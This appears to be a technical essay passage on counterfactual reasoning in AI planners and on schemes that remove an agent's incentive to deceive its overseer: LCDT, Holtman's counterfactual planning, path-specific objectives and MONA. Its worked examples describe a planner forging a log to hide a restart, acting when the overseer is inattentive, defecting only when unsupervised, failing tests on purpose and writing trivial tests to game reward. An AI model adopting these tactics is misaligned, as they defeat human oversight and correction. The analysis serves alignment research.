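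Balke and Pearl's twin network, introduced in 1994, avoids this by putting both courses of events in one graph. The actual branch is the original model. The hypothetical branch is a copy, with a star on each node, and each copied node takes the same noise as its original. The planner cuts the arrows into action* and sets it to B. It then enters what it observed in the actual branch and asks for an ordinary conditional probability:

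P(stop* | action = A, reply = quick, action* = B) = 0.9

Any standard program for inference in Bayesian networks can do this calculation. Information passes from the actual branch to the hypothetical one only through the noise.

The copying can create two nodes for a single variable, a problem that *What Counterfactuals Can Be Tested* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2007) identified and corrected. The restart doesn't affect whether the overseer was attentive, so "attention" and "attention*" are the same variable. Suppose tiredness makes overseers both less attentive and quicker to stop an agent. The twin network then has an open path from attention through tiredness to stop*, even if attention* is known. Anyone reading the graph by the usual rules would think that learning the value of attention could further improve the prediction of stop*, but it can't, because attention* has the same value.

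Shpitser and Pearl fix this by merging duplicate nodes, starting at the top of the graph and working down. Two nodes are the same variable if they have the same function and the same noise, and their corresponding parents are either the same node or known to have the same value. The merged node keeps the children of both. An event that requires different values for two nodes that turn out to be the same has probability zero.

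They also allow more than two branches, since some questions need them. A question can involve three courses of events, as when a doctor asks how a patient would have responded to another dose of one drug, given the dose the patient took and how an intermediate symptom responds to a second drug.

Merging also makes the calculation smaller, which is why *Counterfactual diagnosis* (2019) uses it in twin networks for medical diagnosis. *Counterfactual Graphical Models* (2025) proposes a different graph, the ancestral multi-world network, for several branches at once. The paper proves that the usual path-blocking test finds every independence that follows from the causal graph when applied to this network, whereas it can miss some in the original twin network. With Shpitser and Pearl's graphs, the test may also find them all, but a program might have to build exponentially many graphs.

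### Which parts of the overseer the branches may share

In general, the branches share whatever the changed action cannot affect. *Causal Calculus in the Presence of Cycles, Latent Confounders and Selection Bias* (2019) builds its twin network this way, merging every node that is not a descendant of the action. For the maintenance agent, the branches share the agent's condition and the overseer's attention, but they need separate nodes for the action, what the overseer sees, what the overseer concludes from it, the stop and the payoff.

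The planner therefore has to divide the overseer's beliefs. Both branches share what the overseer believed before the agent acted, including the belief that sound agents restart databases 1% of the time. The twin network thus treats the restart as an unannounced change. Balke and Pearl mention the alternative in a footnote, where they set aside the economist Robert Lucas's critique, which concerns people who change their behaviour when they become aware of an intervention.

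The overseer's conclusions after the agent acts apply only to the branch where it took that action. This morning the overseer saw a report, and their probability of a malfunction fell to 0.010. If the planner copies that belief into the hypothetical branch, the simulated overseer sees a restart but remains as reassured as if they had seen a report. They don't stop the agent, and the restart scores 9.8. This is the error of treating the overseer as blind, and it is easy to make because the planner is supposed to keep what it knows about the human. The planner should keep only the facts about the person that would have been the same under either action, and recompute the rest.

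The opposite mistake is to let the simulated overseer see both what the agent chose to do and what happened in the supposition. A program might do this by adding the hypothetical restart to a log that already contains the morning's report. The report indicates a sound agent, and someone else seems to have caused the restart, so the overseer's probability of a malfunction stays at 0.010. The overseer again does not stop the agent and the score is 9.8, but this time the overseer has in effect been told about the intervention.

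The two branches can share the overseer's attention only because a restart does not affect it. Suppose restarts set off a pager that alerts half of all inattentive overseers. After a slow reply, the chance of a stop following a restart would be 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575, and the restart would have earned −1.7. A planner that copied attention from the actual branch would still calculate 6.8. It could copy whether the overseer was away from the desk, but it would have to recompute whether the overseer noticed.

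### Before the action, ordinary updating is enough

Most planning concerns actions that nobody has taken yet, and for these the twin network's second branch doesn't change the result. Suppose that before choosing, the agent sends the overseer a routine message, and that each type of overseer, attentive or inattentive, answers quickly at its same rate as before. If the answer comes quickly, the planner raises the probability that the overseer is attentive to 0.9 by ordinary updating. It then applies do(B) and gets 9.8 − 18 = −8.2, the same figure a twin network would give.

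The two methods agree because the restart can't change an answer that has already arrived. If the evidence e consists only of things the action cannot affect, it is the same in both branches, and so

P(payoff under B | e) = P(payoff | do(B), e)

The left side is the counterfactual, and the right side can be computed from the graph and its tables alone. This holds for everything a planner can observe before it acts, including an urge to restart the database.

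In the morning's example, the evidence was an effect of the action. The overseer acknowledged a report, and under a restart there would have been no report to acknowledge. If the planner set the action to B, the restart, and then conditioned on the acknowledgement, it would be describing a situation that can't occur. It needs one branch where the report and its acknowledgement happened and another where the restart happened instead.

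Looking back is useful when a planner needs to find out why things have not gone as expected. Balke and Pearl give the example of plan repair, in which the planner has to work out whether its earlier decisions or outside events were to blame. An engineer reviewing an incident asks the same kind of question. But a planner that only wants to know how attentive the overseer will be tomorrow can treat this morning's reply as ordinary evidence, without imagining how the morning could have gone differently.

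### Noise that no experiment can reveal

The maintenance example gives definite answers because attention fully determines the overseer's reaction, but real people are less predictable. Suppose the planner knows only that overseers stop the agent after a third of reports and two-thirds of restarts, whatever the agent's condition. This morning the overseer stopped it after a report. Would the same overseer have stopped it after a restart?

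Two different populations of overseers fit these rates. The proportions come from Vlontzos and colleagues, who use them for a risk factor and a disease.

| Kind of overseer | Population with contrarians | Population without contrarians |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the agent only after a restart | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Never stops the agent | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Always stops the agent | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Stops the agent only after a report (contrarian) | 1/6 | 0 |

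This morning's overseer either always stops the agent or is a contrarian. If contrarians exist, the two kinds are equally common, so a restart would have led to a stop with probability ½ and earned −0.2 on average. If there are no contrarians, a restart would certainly have led to a stop and earned −10.2.

No experiment can decide between these answers, since it would have to show the same overseer a report and a restart on the same occasion. Shpitser and Pearl make this point about patients, who can't both receive a treatment and go without it. But both populations stop two-thirds of restarts, so the planner expects about −3.5 from the next restart either way.

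The stopping rates alone don't determine the answer to the hindsight question, because they are consistent with any probability from 0 to 1. For example, if two-thirds of overseers stopped only restarts and the other third stopped only reports, the rates would be the same, and this morning's overseer would certainly have let a restart pass.

Balke and Pearl (1994), in *Counterfactual Probabilities*, give a less extreme example, in which Bob makes the same choice as Ann about nine parties in ten. Both stayed away tonight. If Ann had gone, how likely is it that Bob would have gone too? If he occasionally misses parties she goes to because he is ill or has work to finish, the answer is 90%. If he misses them only when he is angry with her, and then always does the opposite of what she does, the answer is 100%, because making the same choice as her tonight shows that he isn't angry. Their constraints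 allow any probability from about 89% to 100%, which is narrow enough to be useful.

Data can settle some counterfactuals. Shpitser and Pearl note that when there are only two actions, experiments and records together determine how the other action would have turned out on the occasions when the agent took this one. One example is the restart's value of −2.10 on occasions when the agent would naturally have filed the report. Data may not be enough when the question also includes something that happened after the action, such as a stop.

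*Causal graphs and counterfactuals*, a forum post on the same problem, notes that an engineer could build a device with either kind of mechanism. The planner can read the overseer's mechanism from the code if the overseer is a script, but has to assume one if the overseer is human.

### The Gumbel-max assumption

A programmer can make such an assumption without noticing. To simulate an overseer with several possible responses, a program can divide the interval from 0 to 1 into one segment per response, draw a random number from that interval, and choose the response whose segment contains it. Reusing that number in the hypothetical branch seems like a natural way to keep the noise fixed.

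Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, show that the result depends on the order of the stretches. These are their numbers, with an overseer's responses as labels:

| Response | After a report | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0.25 | 0 |
| Acknowledge it | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Ask a question | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Stop the agent | 0.20 | 0.50 |

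The overseer acknowledged the report, so the random number lay between 0.25 and 0.5. With the responses in the table's order, the same number after a restart falls in the range for asking a question. If the programmer had listed stopping before asking, it would fall in the range for a stop. Getting a question is also odd because questions are less likely after a restart than after a report, while acknowledgements are equally likely after both.

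Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. The outcome can switch from the observed one to another only if the other outcome's probability is multiplied by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. In the table, the factor is 1 for acknowledging, about 0.83 for asking and 2.5 for stopping. An overseer who acknowledged the report would therefore have either acknowledged the restart too or stopped the agent.

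The Gumbel-max model is one mechanism that meets this condition. For each possible outcome, it draws a separate noise value g = −log(−log u), where u is uniform between 0 and 1. It adds g to the logarithm of the outcome's probability and picks the outcome with the highest total. For the counterfactual, the planner infers the noise values that gave the observed outcome the highest total, keeps them, substitutes the new probabilities and again picks the outcome with the highest total. In the example, the overseer would still have acknowledged the restart with probability 0.77 and would have stopped the agent with probability 0.23, regardless of the order in which the outcomes are listed.

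Data can't show whether the Gumbel-max model is right, as Oberst and Sontag acknowledge. With only two outcomes and two actions, stability implies monotonicity, which means that an action that makes an outcome more likely overall never prevents it in an individual case. This assumption excludes contrarians. It is sensible for many risk factors and diseases but more doubtful for people, since an overseer who had been waiting for a restart might well object to another report, and Bob when angry is a contrarian by definition.

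Vlontzos and colleagues build a similar assumption into a neural network. Their deep twin network has one output for the actual treatment and one for each alternative, all sharing the same noise. After training, they draw many noise values, keep those that reproduce the observed outcome, and read the counterfactual from the output for the alternative treatment. They require the mechanism to be monotonic, given a ranking of treatments and outcomes, a stronger condition than stability.

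The test used German credit records to estimate how likely it was that applicants rated as bad risks would have been good risks with a different account status. Without the monotonicity constraint, the network tended to give higher probabilities to applicants whose accounts got worse (7% to 19%) than to those whose accounts improved (3% to 13%), though with wide margins of error. With the constraint, the order was sensible, at 30% to 45% for an improvement and 7% to 35% for a deterioration. Strict monotonicity would make the figures for a deterioration zero, so the training imposed the constraint only in part.

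A more cautious planner can compute the range of answers under every noise model that fits. *Robust Counterfactual Inference in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) does this for tasks with many steps, where the Gumbel-max model had become a common choice. Loose bounds at each step compound until the overall range is useless, so the method adds two assumptions to tighten them. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) also allows for error in the estimated probabilities themselves. Under the Gumbel-max model, an outcome becomes likelier in the counterfactual as its own probability rises and the others fall, so the paper bounds the answer by setting all the probabilities to their extremes. For the maintenance agent, a range that includes both −10.2 and −0.2 at least shows that the records don't determine how badly a restart would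 have gone.

### Replaying the past to choose and check policies

Counterfactuals average out to the ordinary prediction, so a planner with a perfect model gains nothing by replaying old occasions when it compares policies. Buesing and colleagues argue for replaying them because models are imperfect. It may be easy to predict what happens in a given situation but hard to predict which situations arise, and records of real occasions help with predicting which ones do.

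Suppose the maintenance agent's planner wrongly believes that overseers are attentive only 30% of the time. If it simulates from scratch, it values a restart at 9.8 − 6 = 3.8, when the true value is −2.2. If it instead replays its records, where 60% of replies were quick, it infers a 0.72 probability of attention after each quick reply and 0.048 after each slow one. The average across the records is 0.45, which puts the value of a restart at about 0.8 and removes about half of the error.

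Buesing and colleagues tested the idea on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Each square appeared empty 90% of the time regardless of what it contained, so the player saw little of the board. A learned generator of starting positions often produced puzzles with no solution, and policies performed very differently on the generated puzzles than on real ones. When the researchers inferred each starting position from a complete recorded game of 50 steps, they could evaluate policies accurately. The error shrank as they used more of each game. Reweighting the recorded games, a common alternative, gave relative errors above 0.8.

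They then trained policies in the same way, a method they call counterfactually guided policy search. For every recorded game, they inferred the starting position and simulated ten alternative games from it. The resulting policies outperformed those trained on generated positions and those trained on positions inferred from the first observation alone.

The researchers made the experiment considerably easier by supplying the true rules of the game. The network that inferred starting positions was also given the real ones during training. Sokoban has no people in it, whereas a planner replaying its past with an overseer would have to infer the overseer's unrecorded state of mind, using a model of human reactions that may be wrong. Buesing and colleagues warn that, when inference is poor, an agent can attribute a bad outcome to its own action when its surroundings caused it, and so overestimate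 the alternatives.

Oberst and Sontag use counterfactuals to find faults in a policy rather than to train one. They simulated 1,000 sepsis patients treated under a nearly optimal policy, then learned a model from the records after removing glucose levels and diabetes status. A new policy trained on that model looked better than the original by standard estimates but was worse. Counterfactual evaluation was just as optimistic on average, but it identified the 10% of patients who had died and who, according to the model, would probably have lived under the new policy. In one such case, the new policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low, a mistake that a doctor reading the chart could have seen.

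The same check would work for an agent with an overseer. An engineer could list the times the planner calculates that a restart would have gone unpunished, then ask the overseers on duty what they would have done. Their answers would show whether the planner had simulated an overseer who was blind to the restart or had been told about it, and whether it had correctly learned when nobody was watching.

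### Effects that pass through the overseer

Another action might have led to a better outcome because it was better in itself, or only because people would have reacted to it differently. *Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou et al., 2023) discusses an AI system that recommends treatments to a clinician. A different recommendation might have saved the patient because it was the better treatment, or because it would have prompted the clinician to do something else. The total counterfactual effect combines the two, so it can mislead anyone trying to hold the system to account.

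Their measure isolates the part of an effect that passes through chosen people by comparing three courses of events. For the maintenance agent after a quick reply, the first is what happened, a report worth 6. The second is the hypothetical restart, used to determine how the overseer would have reacted. In the third, the agent files the report but the overseer reacts as they would have to the restart, which gives 6 − 18 = −12. The effect through the overseer is the third value minus the first, or −18. The rest of the restart's effect is a gain of 3.8, so the total effect is −14.2.

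*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (2024) extends this to longer sequences. It splits an action's total effect into the part that passes through other agents' later actions and the part that passes through changes in the environment, then divides the first part among the individual agents.

After a slow reply, the restart would have gained the same 3.8 directly and lost only 3 through the overseer, so it beats the report by 0.8. Separating the two effects shows that this advantage depends on the overseer's inattention, since at the usual level of attention the loss through the overseer would be 12. An engineer who saw only the total might conclude that the agent should restart databases more often. A designer could also use the split to build a planner that ignores the effect through the overseer, but that would change the planner's objective as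 well as its predictions.

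## Removing the action's influence on humans from the planner's model

A planner with an accurate model of its overseer can use that model against the overseer, for instance by restarting the database when the overseer probably isn't looking. Some researchers therefore propose making the model wrong on purpose. If the planner's calculations leave out its effect on people, it has nothing to gain by deceiving them.

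### Lonely causal decision theory

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, start from causal decision theory. Their "lonely" version, LCDT, edits the causal graph first:

1. Tag every node that is some agent's decision, including the planner's own later decisions.
2. Follow each path from the planner's present action to a tagged node, and cut the last arrow on it.
3. Assume a fixed prior over the planner's own action, and average the other agent's response over that prior to fill the gap.
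4. Set the action and compute its expected payoff as usual.

Because only the last arrow is removed, the planner still predicts that a restart will leave a log entry, but not that the entry will affect anyone who reads it.

In the maintenance example, the stop is the overseer's decision, so the planner cuts the arrow from its action to the stop. A natural prior is the overall rate of restarts, 0.0198. The chance of a stop then stays at its everyday level of about 1.2%, whatever the agent does. This lowers each score by 0.24. The restart scores 9.56, the same as for the planner that mistakenly adjusted for the stop, and the report scores 5.76, so the planner restarts the database.

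LCDT deliberately models the overseer as responding to the agent's usual behaviour instead of to the action under consideration.

The benefit appears when the agent can deceive the overseer. Suppose the overseer learns of restarts only from a log, and the agent can forge an entry so that a restart looks like a routine report. Forging reduces the agent's reward by 1. A causal planner with a correct model values the hidden restart at 9.8 − 1 = 8.8, more than the 6 it assigns to reporting, so it forges the log. An LCDT planner with the same prior values the hidden restart at 8.56 and the open one at 9.56. It still prefers restarting to reporting, but it has no reason to hide the restart, so it restarts openly and the overseer finds out.

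Shimi and Hubinger admit that it isn't clear how to compute the prior, but they note that it doesn't affect the choice in any of their test problems. It doesn't affect the choice here either, because it lowers both scores by the same amount. It matters when the other agent's decision changes the value of the planner's action. If a stop in the middle of a restart corrupted the database, causing a further loss of 400, a planner with the prior of 0.0198 would score the restart at 4.81 and file the report, while one with a prior of one restart in a thousand would score it at about 9.55 and go ahead.

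### The authors' test problems

Shimi and Hubinger call their theory myopic, and they want a planner that takes the obvious best action now instead of biding its time. They test the theory on small decision problems in which an ordinary causal planner would deceive.

In "iterated imitation", the agent earns a point each time it makes the same choice as a human, and it knows what the human will choose in every round but the last. The last round has a larger prize for matching. If the agent has failed to match the human in every earlier round, the human copies its last choice, so it is certain to win the prize. Otherwise the human chooses at random, and the agent wins half the time. With ten earlier rounds, a causal planner fails them all on purpose whenever the prize is worth more than 20 points, because this gives it a higher expected score. An LCDT planner has cut the arrows from its earlier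 choices to the human's last one, so it sees no benefit in failing and matches the human in each earlier round.

In the "deception problem", an agent can't tell whether it is in a supervised test or in unsupervised use. Defecting in a test earns 1 and ends the run, while defecting when unsupervised earns 4. If the agent cooperates, it earns nothing and moves on to the next round, forgetting where it was. With one round of each kind, an agent that always defects earns 1, while one that defects with probability 5/8 averages about 1.56 because it sometimes passes the test and defects afterwards. The post gives the probability as 1/3, which is the answer for the payoffs of an older puzzle, the absent-minded driver.

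The LCDT planner always defects. It assumes that nothing it does in a test affects the overseer, so it has no preference between cooperating and defecting during the test, while defecting is better in unsupervised use. Shimi and Hubinger want this result because an agent with bad aims then reveals them in the first test.

A weaker cut, which let the planner trace its influence through just one other agent, brought back deliberate failure in iterated imitation. A stronger cut removed the arrows between all agents, so that nobody in the model influenced anybody else, and this made the planner unable to predict people who work together.

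### What the planner can no longer do

An LCDT planner has no reason to ask a human to open a door, because it doesn't expect the request to change what the human does. For the same reason, it can't learn to please a human who scores its work. Shimi and Hubinger find that when its payoff is a human's approval, it is indifferent between all its options. If a program computes the score directly, the planner's model keeps the arrow from its action to the score, and it chooses correctly.

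Under LCDT, the maintenance agent rejects an honest option along with the dishonest one. Suppose it could satisfy the overseer by explaining the restart beforehand, and that explaining lowers the payoff by 1, as forging the log does. The explained restart is actually worth 8.8, the best result available without deception. LCDT scores it at 8.56, the same as the forged log, so the planner skips the explanation.

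Shimi and Hubinger's answer is to use LCDT for imitation, where the agent doesn't need to influence anyone. Their main candidate for the agent to imitate is HCH, an imagined setup where a person answers questions with the help of simulated copies of that person, who can consult further copies. A causal planner that could edit its own model of HCH would make the model easier to predict, for instance by having it always give the same answer. An LCDT planner has no incentive to do this, because it cuts the arrows leading out of any decision to modify itself.

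Removing this influence also doesn't prevent some kinds of scheming. LCDT allows long-term plans that don't work by influencing other agents' decisions. For example, a planner has a reason to start building a factory if it expects, based on its prior, that its later self will keep working on it.

An LCDT planner can also exploit what it already knows about people. In a comment on the post, the safety researcher Koen Holtman describes a robot footballer that shoots from so close that the goalkeeper must dive before seeing the kick. The robot is stronger on the left, so the goalkeeper tends to dive left, and the robot shoots right. Holtman first attributed this to LCDT's prior, but then accepted a correction. The goalkeeper doesn't respond to the kick, so there is no arrow from the kick to the dive to cut, and an LCDT planner plays exactly as a causal one would.

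### The burnt kite

Joe Collman raised the main objections in the comments on the post. In his example, a planner can either remark on the weather or burn a kite that a human is flying. Suppose its prior gives burning a probability of 10%. Once the action's influence on the human is cut, the simulated human still has a kite to steer nine times out of ten, even when the planner evaluates burning it. The planner must either conclude that burning does nothing or predict that the kite is gone and the human is probably still flying it.

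LCDT's conclusions depend on how someone drew the graph. Collman considers a planner that could delete itself to free disk space. LCDT treats the planner's later decisions as another agent's, so it assumes they will stay the same after the deletion. If an arrow runs straight from the deletion to the free space, deleting looks worthwhile. In another graph of the same computer, the path runs through the space that the future agent takes up. If that graph counts this space as part of the agent, deleting seems to achieve nothing.

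Collman worries most about harm, because an LCDT planner will accept any amount of damage for a tiny gain elsewhere if the damage affects its payoff only through people's decisions. He expects such a planner to behave unacceptably for almost any goal in almost any environment where it could harm people as a side effect.

Hubinger accepts the odd model and replies that LCDT is meant to produce an agent that never deceives, not one that is already safe. If the agent is going to delete itself, it will do so in training, where engineers can see and correct this. They can then trust good behaviour in training, since the agent had no reason to fake it.

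This reply is persuasive for faults that show up in training. But an agent that deletes itself only when the disk is nearly full will look fine if the disk never fills up during training. Collman also describes a planner that predicts which of two buttons a person will press and swaps the wires behind them. The swap changes what the person's choice does but doesn't influence the choice itself, so LCDT allows it. The planner has no reason to either hide or reveal the wiring. If engineers keep correcting the tricks they notice, the ones they miss will remain.

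Holtman replies to the kite example that the model is strange but still works as a calculation. A causal model returns a score for any action, and here it would describe a human who goes through the motions of flying a kite, perhaps holding a rope with nothing on the end. Holtman concedes that bad inputs may produce bad decisions, particularly if a learned model has to predict situations far from its training data. Nobody in the exchange offers a case where an LCDT planner changes what a human is able to do and still predicts the combined result sensibly. Shimi thinks the planner doesn't need to do this, because imitation never requires it.

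### Changing the agent's software in the planning world

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, leaves people's reactions in the model and changes the agent instead. He separates the learning world, where the agent acts, from the planning world, the model in which it compares actions. The designer deliberately makes the planning world inaccurate in one respect. The agent finds the best action in the planning world and performs it in the learning world.

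For an emergency stop button, Holtman leaves the stopping mechanism out of the planning world. Simulated people can press the button, but the simulated agent keeps running. The planner therefore has no direct incentive to prevent anyone from pressing it. The real agent's software contains the mechanism, so the real button works.

A second design lets people correct the agent's reward function through a terminal. Suppose the current function gives a reward of 1 per paperclip, and the agent can either make 10 paperclips or type in a new function that gives a reward of 10^10000. An ordinary planner types in the new function, and would fight anyone in its way for even a 1% chance of success. Holtman redraws the arrows so that the planning world always uses the function that is in place when planning starts. Typing in a new function then adds no reward, so the agent makes paperclips.

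Unlike LCDT's simulated human, the people in these planning worlds see what the agent does and react to it. They can also discover that their controls don't work. Holtman reports simulations in which these people physically attack the agent because they have no working terminal. The planner then prepares for an attack that real people, whose terminal works, would have no reason to make.

The maintenance agent can have the same problem. Suppose the 20 lost after a stop is the value of the work the agent would otherwise have done. In Holtman's planning world, the overseer sees the restart, becomes suspicious and presses the button, but the agent keeps working. The open restart is worth 9.8 and the forged log 8.8, so the planner has no reason to hide anything. But an overseer whose button has failed might pull out the power cable. If attentive overseers always pulled the cable, the open restart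 would be worth −2.2 again, and the planner would forge the log.

Holtman calls such motives indirect incentives. In his example, a paperclip-making agent plans to threaten people into helping it, and blocks the stop button first to make the threat more effective. One remedy is to edit the planning world further, for instance by giving the people in it powerful weapons so that the agent expects to lose any fight. Holtman warns that this edit may make the agent with the terminal more dangerous.

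### Scoring only the permitted routes

In *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) let the designer choose which effects of an action count towards the agent's objective. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A person's political beliefs are an example. The agent should maximise only the effect of its action that doesn't pass through the delicate part.

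To score an action a, the method first chooses a default action ā and works out the values Z that the delicate variables would take under it. It then computes

score(a) = expected payoff if the agent does a while Z stays as it would have been under ā

The estimate of Z must not depend on the agent's real action, even indirectly, or the agent will again have an incentive to influence Z. Designers can produce such an estimate by simulating a trusted policy, using a rule for how Z normally changes, or freezing Z at its present value.

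In one demonstration, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. If the agent's score is calculated with the person's position held fixed, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path, so it still responds to changes in the delicate state (here, the person's position) but has no reason to cause them.

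In the maintenance agent example, suppose the overseer's suspicion is delicate and the report is the default action. The simulated overseer then behaves as they would after a report, so no stop follows and the restart scores 9.8. If the default were a random draw from the agent's usual behaviour, the restart would score 9.56, as under LCDT.

The table compares the three edits with the correct model. For Holtman's planning world, it assumes that the overseer does nothing more after the button fails.

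| Planner's model or objective | What the simulated overseer responds to after an open restart | Report | Open restart | Restart with forged log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct model | The restart | 6 | −2.2 | 8.8 |
| LCDT | The agent's usual behaviour | 5.76 | 9.56 | 8.56 |
| Holtman's planning world | The restart, then a button that does nothing | 6 | 9.8 | 8.8 |
| Path-specific objective | A report | 6 | 9.8 | 8.8 |

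All three edits make the planner rate the open restart above both the hidden restart and the report, so in each case it chooses an action that real overseers will stop 60% of the time. A designer who doesn't want restarts still has to specify that in the payoff.

A path-specific objective has the advantage of being selective. The usual graphical test finds an incentive to control a variable wherever a path runs from the agent's decision through that variable to the agent's payoff. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override, points out that this test gives the same result whether the agent earns a person's trust honestly or captures the person by manipulation. The two differ only in the path. With a path-specific objective, a designer could let the maintenance agent count the benefit of explaining a restart but not the benefit of forging the log, if the graph has separate paths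 for them. The graph can't establish whether a path for manipulation exists or benefits the agent, so someone has to find that out independently.

Removing a planner's incentive to influence people doesn't stop its actions from influencing them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show this with simulated recommender systems that suggest articles to users, whose tastes shift towards whatever they see. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed the drift without a meaningful loss of accuracy. But preferences still drifted, and they drifted even when the recommendations were random. The method is safe only if the delicate state is "stable", meaning that unintended side effects are unlikely to do harm. Proving stability seems hard, and the researchers point out that earlier proposals of this kind relied on an unstated assumption of stability.

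### Beliefs or objective

LCDT changes what the planner predicts, while a path-specific objective changes what it scores. For a single choice, this makes no difference. A causal planner computes

Σ P(outcome | do(a)) × U(outcome), summed over outcomes

and it can get the same ranking of actions by altering the probabilities P or the utilities U. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt use this equivalence in their proof. A policy that is optimal for the path-specific objective is also optimal for the ordinary payoff in a model with the forbidden arrows removed.

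Removing the action's influence on humans from the agent's actual beliefs causes problems when the agent uses its model for anything besides choosing an action. A maintenance agent that believed stops follow 1.2% of restarts would soon see that they follow 60%, and ordinary learning would undo the removal. It also couldn't warn anyone that a restart would probably alarm the overseer. Shimi and Hubinger avoid the first problem by removing the influence only while the agent is making a decision, so it can keep and update an accurate model the rest of the time.

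Another commenter on the post doubted that this would last, since an agent able to build a causal model should notice that arrows are missing. Hubinger answered that an LCDT agent would know about the missing arrows but wouldn't care about them, and that it would never see a benefit in changing its own decision rule. Whether an agent cares about an effect it knows about depends on its objective, so on this reading LCDT also removes the action's influence on humans from the objective, although it is described as removing it from the agent's beliefs.

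Describing the removal as an objective lets the planner keep an undistorted prediction, which engineers can check against what overseers really do. It also makes the designer state openly which effects the agent should ignore. This approach doesn't solve the burnt kite problem, though. The planner now correctly predicts an angry human without a kite, but it still scores the fire using a hypothetical human who reacts as if the kite were there.

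Work since 2025 has applied the cut during training. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains an agent to maximise only the reward for its current step, plus an overseer's judgement of how useful that step will be later. The overseer must judge this without seeing the consequences. Training therefore gives the agent no reason to set up a later trick, even if it knows how to.

In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write correct but trivial tests that almost any code would pass. The agent trained with *MONA* earned less measured reward, but its code did much better on a separate set of high-quality tests. This advantage depends on preventing outcomes from influencing the approval. When the researchers allowed that influence, multi-step tricks could return.

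*MONA* and LCDT remove different causal links. An LCDT planner ignores its effect on people, so human approval can't guide it. An agent trained with *MONA* depends on human approval, and Farquhar, Varma and colleagues acknowledge that it still has an incentive to mislead the approver. In the maintenance example, an approver who foresaw the overseer's reaction could deduct 12 from the restart, and the agent would learn to file reports. It might also learn to describe restarts in a way that wins approval. *MONA* also keeps agents from learning good strategies that their overseers can't recognise as good. The researchers don't recommend *MONA* for current systems, where they consider the risks limited.

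### Finding the agents in a learned model

All of LCDT's guarantees depend on the tags. The overseer's decision is a labelled node in a hand-drawn graph, but a learned model may contain no such node. Shimi and Hubinger describe a model that represents a human as a mechanism with many parts, none of which is an agent. LCDT would then cut no links, and the planner would be free to deceive.

Holtman describes the opposite difficulty, in which one variable represents a large part of the surroundings, including vases, conveyor belts and people. Tagging that variable would stop the planner from predicting what happens to the vases, so someone would first have to move the people into a separate variable. Holtman thinks even imperfect tags would suppress some kinds of manipulation.

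How much deception LCDT prevents depends on which systems it fails to treat as agents. Suppose a monitoring script watches the maintenance agent's log and stops the agent after 60% of restarts. The script never adapts, so it isn't an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition, and LCDT keeps the arrow from the planner's action to the script. The planner then values the open restart at −2.2 and forging the log at 8.8, so it forges the log. Anyone who reads the log later will also be deceived, even though the planner had no interest in deceiving them.

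Tagging too much is safer but makes the planner useless. If the tags included the operating system that carries out the restart, the planner would predict the same result from commanding a restart as from doing nothing. Shimi and Hubinger suggest teaching the planner to copy the way people attribute agency, because people tend to see agents where there are none, which is the safer error. They also expect that large language models may already have a usable concept of an agent, since so much of their training text relies on one, but they offer no test of either idea.

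Path-specific objectives need the same information and more. The unsolved problems Farquhar, Carey and Everitt list include finding the right causal graph and observing states such as beliefs, which may be hard to measure. For effects that unfold over more than one step, a designer can't measure the score by experiment either, because it combines the agent's real action with a human reaction to a different one. A designer can compute the score in a simulator, but the result then depends on how well the simulator models the human. They also note that deciding which parts of a person's mind should count as delicate is a complicated ethical question.

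## How learned world models take in the action, in reinforcement learning and driving

Surgery, twin networks and LCDT all start from an editable causal graph, which most learned world models don't have. These models are neural networks that take the action as an input. To predict the result of doing B, a planner sets that input to B, much as an intervention would. But the network learned what follows B from cases where some policy chose B, usually for a reason. If that reason also affected the outcome and isn't in the network's inputs, the network has learned P(outcome | B), and the planner will wrongly use it as P(outcome | do(B)).

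### Where the action enters MuZero and Dreamer

MuZero, which DeepMind published in 2019, plans with three networks. The first turns the agent's observations so far into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate action, and outputs a reward and the next hidden state. The third estimates how much reward will follow from a hidden state and which actions look promising there. To look five moves ahead, the planner runs the second network five times, feeding in one action each time, without predicting what the agent would see.

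Dreamer, a family of agents by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, does predict this in compressed form. The model in DreamerV3 (2023) summarises each observation in a short code. It computes the code from the observation during real experience and draws it from its own prediction during imagined experience. The next state depends on the previous state, the code and the action. Dreamer trains its policy on these imagined futures. Dreamer 4 (2025) uses a transformer instead of a recurrent network, and it learned to mine diamonds in Minecraft from recorded play alone.

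The two designs differ in what information the model has when it receives the second action. In the training data, the agent chose its second action after seeing the result of the first. MuZero's model receives that action but not what the agent saw. Dreamer's policy acts on the model's own state, which includes the code, so in data from that policy the action adds no information about the world beyond what is in that state.

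MuZero's omission is harmless in chess or Go, where the position and the moves determine everything that follows, but it can do harm when chance intervenes between two actions. Stochastic MuZero, a 2022 version, therefore splits each step in two. It first predicts the effect of the action, then takes in a code for the chance event, which it has learned to extract from the next observation.

### The bear in the forest

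Rezende, Danihelka and colleagues (2020), in *Causally Correct Partial Models for Reinforcement Learning*, call a model partial if it leaves out some of what the agent will observe. In their example, an agent can stay at home for a reward of 0.6 or visit a forest, where it meets a teddy bear or a grizzly bear, each with probability ½. Hugging a teddy earns 1, hugging a grizzly earns −0.5, and running away from either earns 0.

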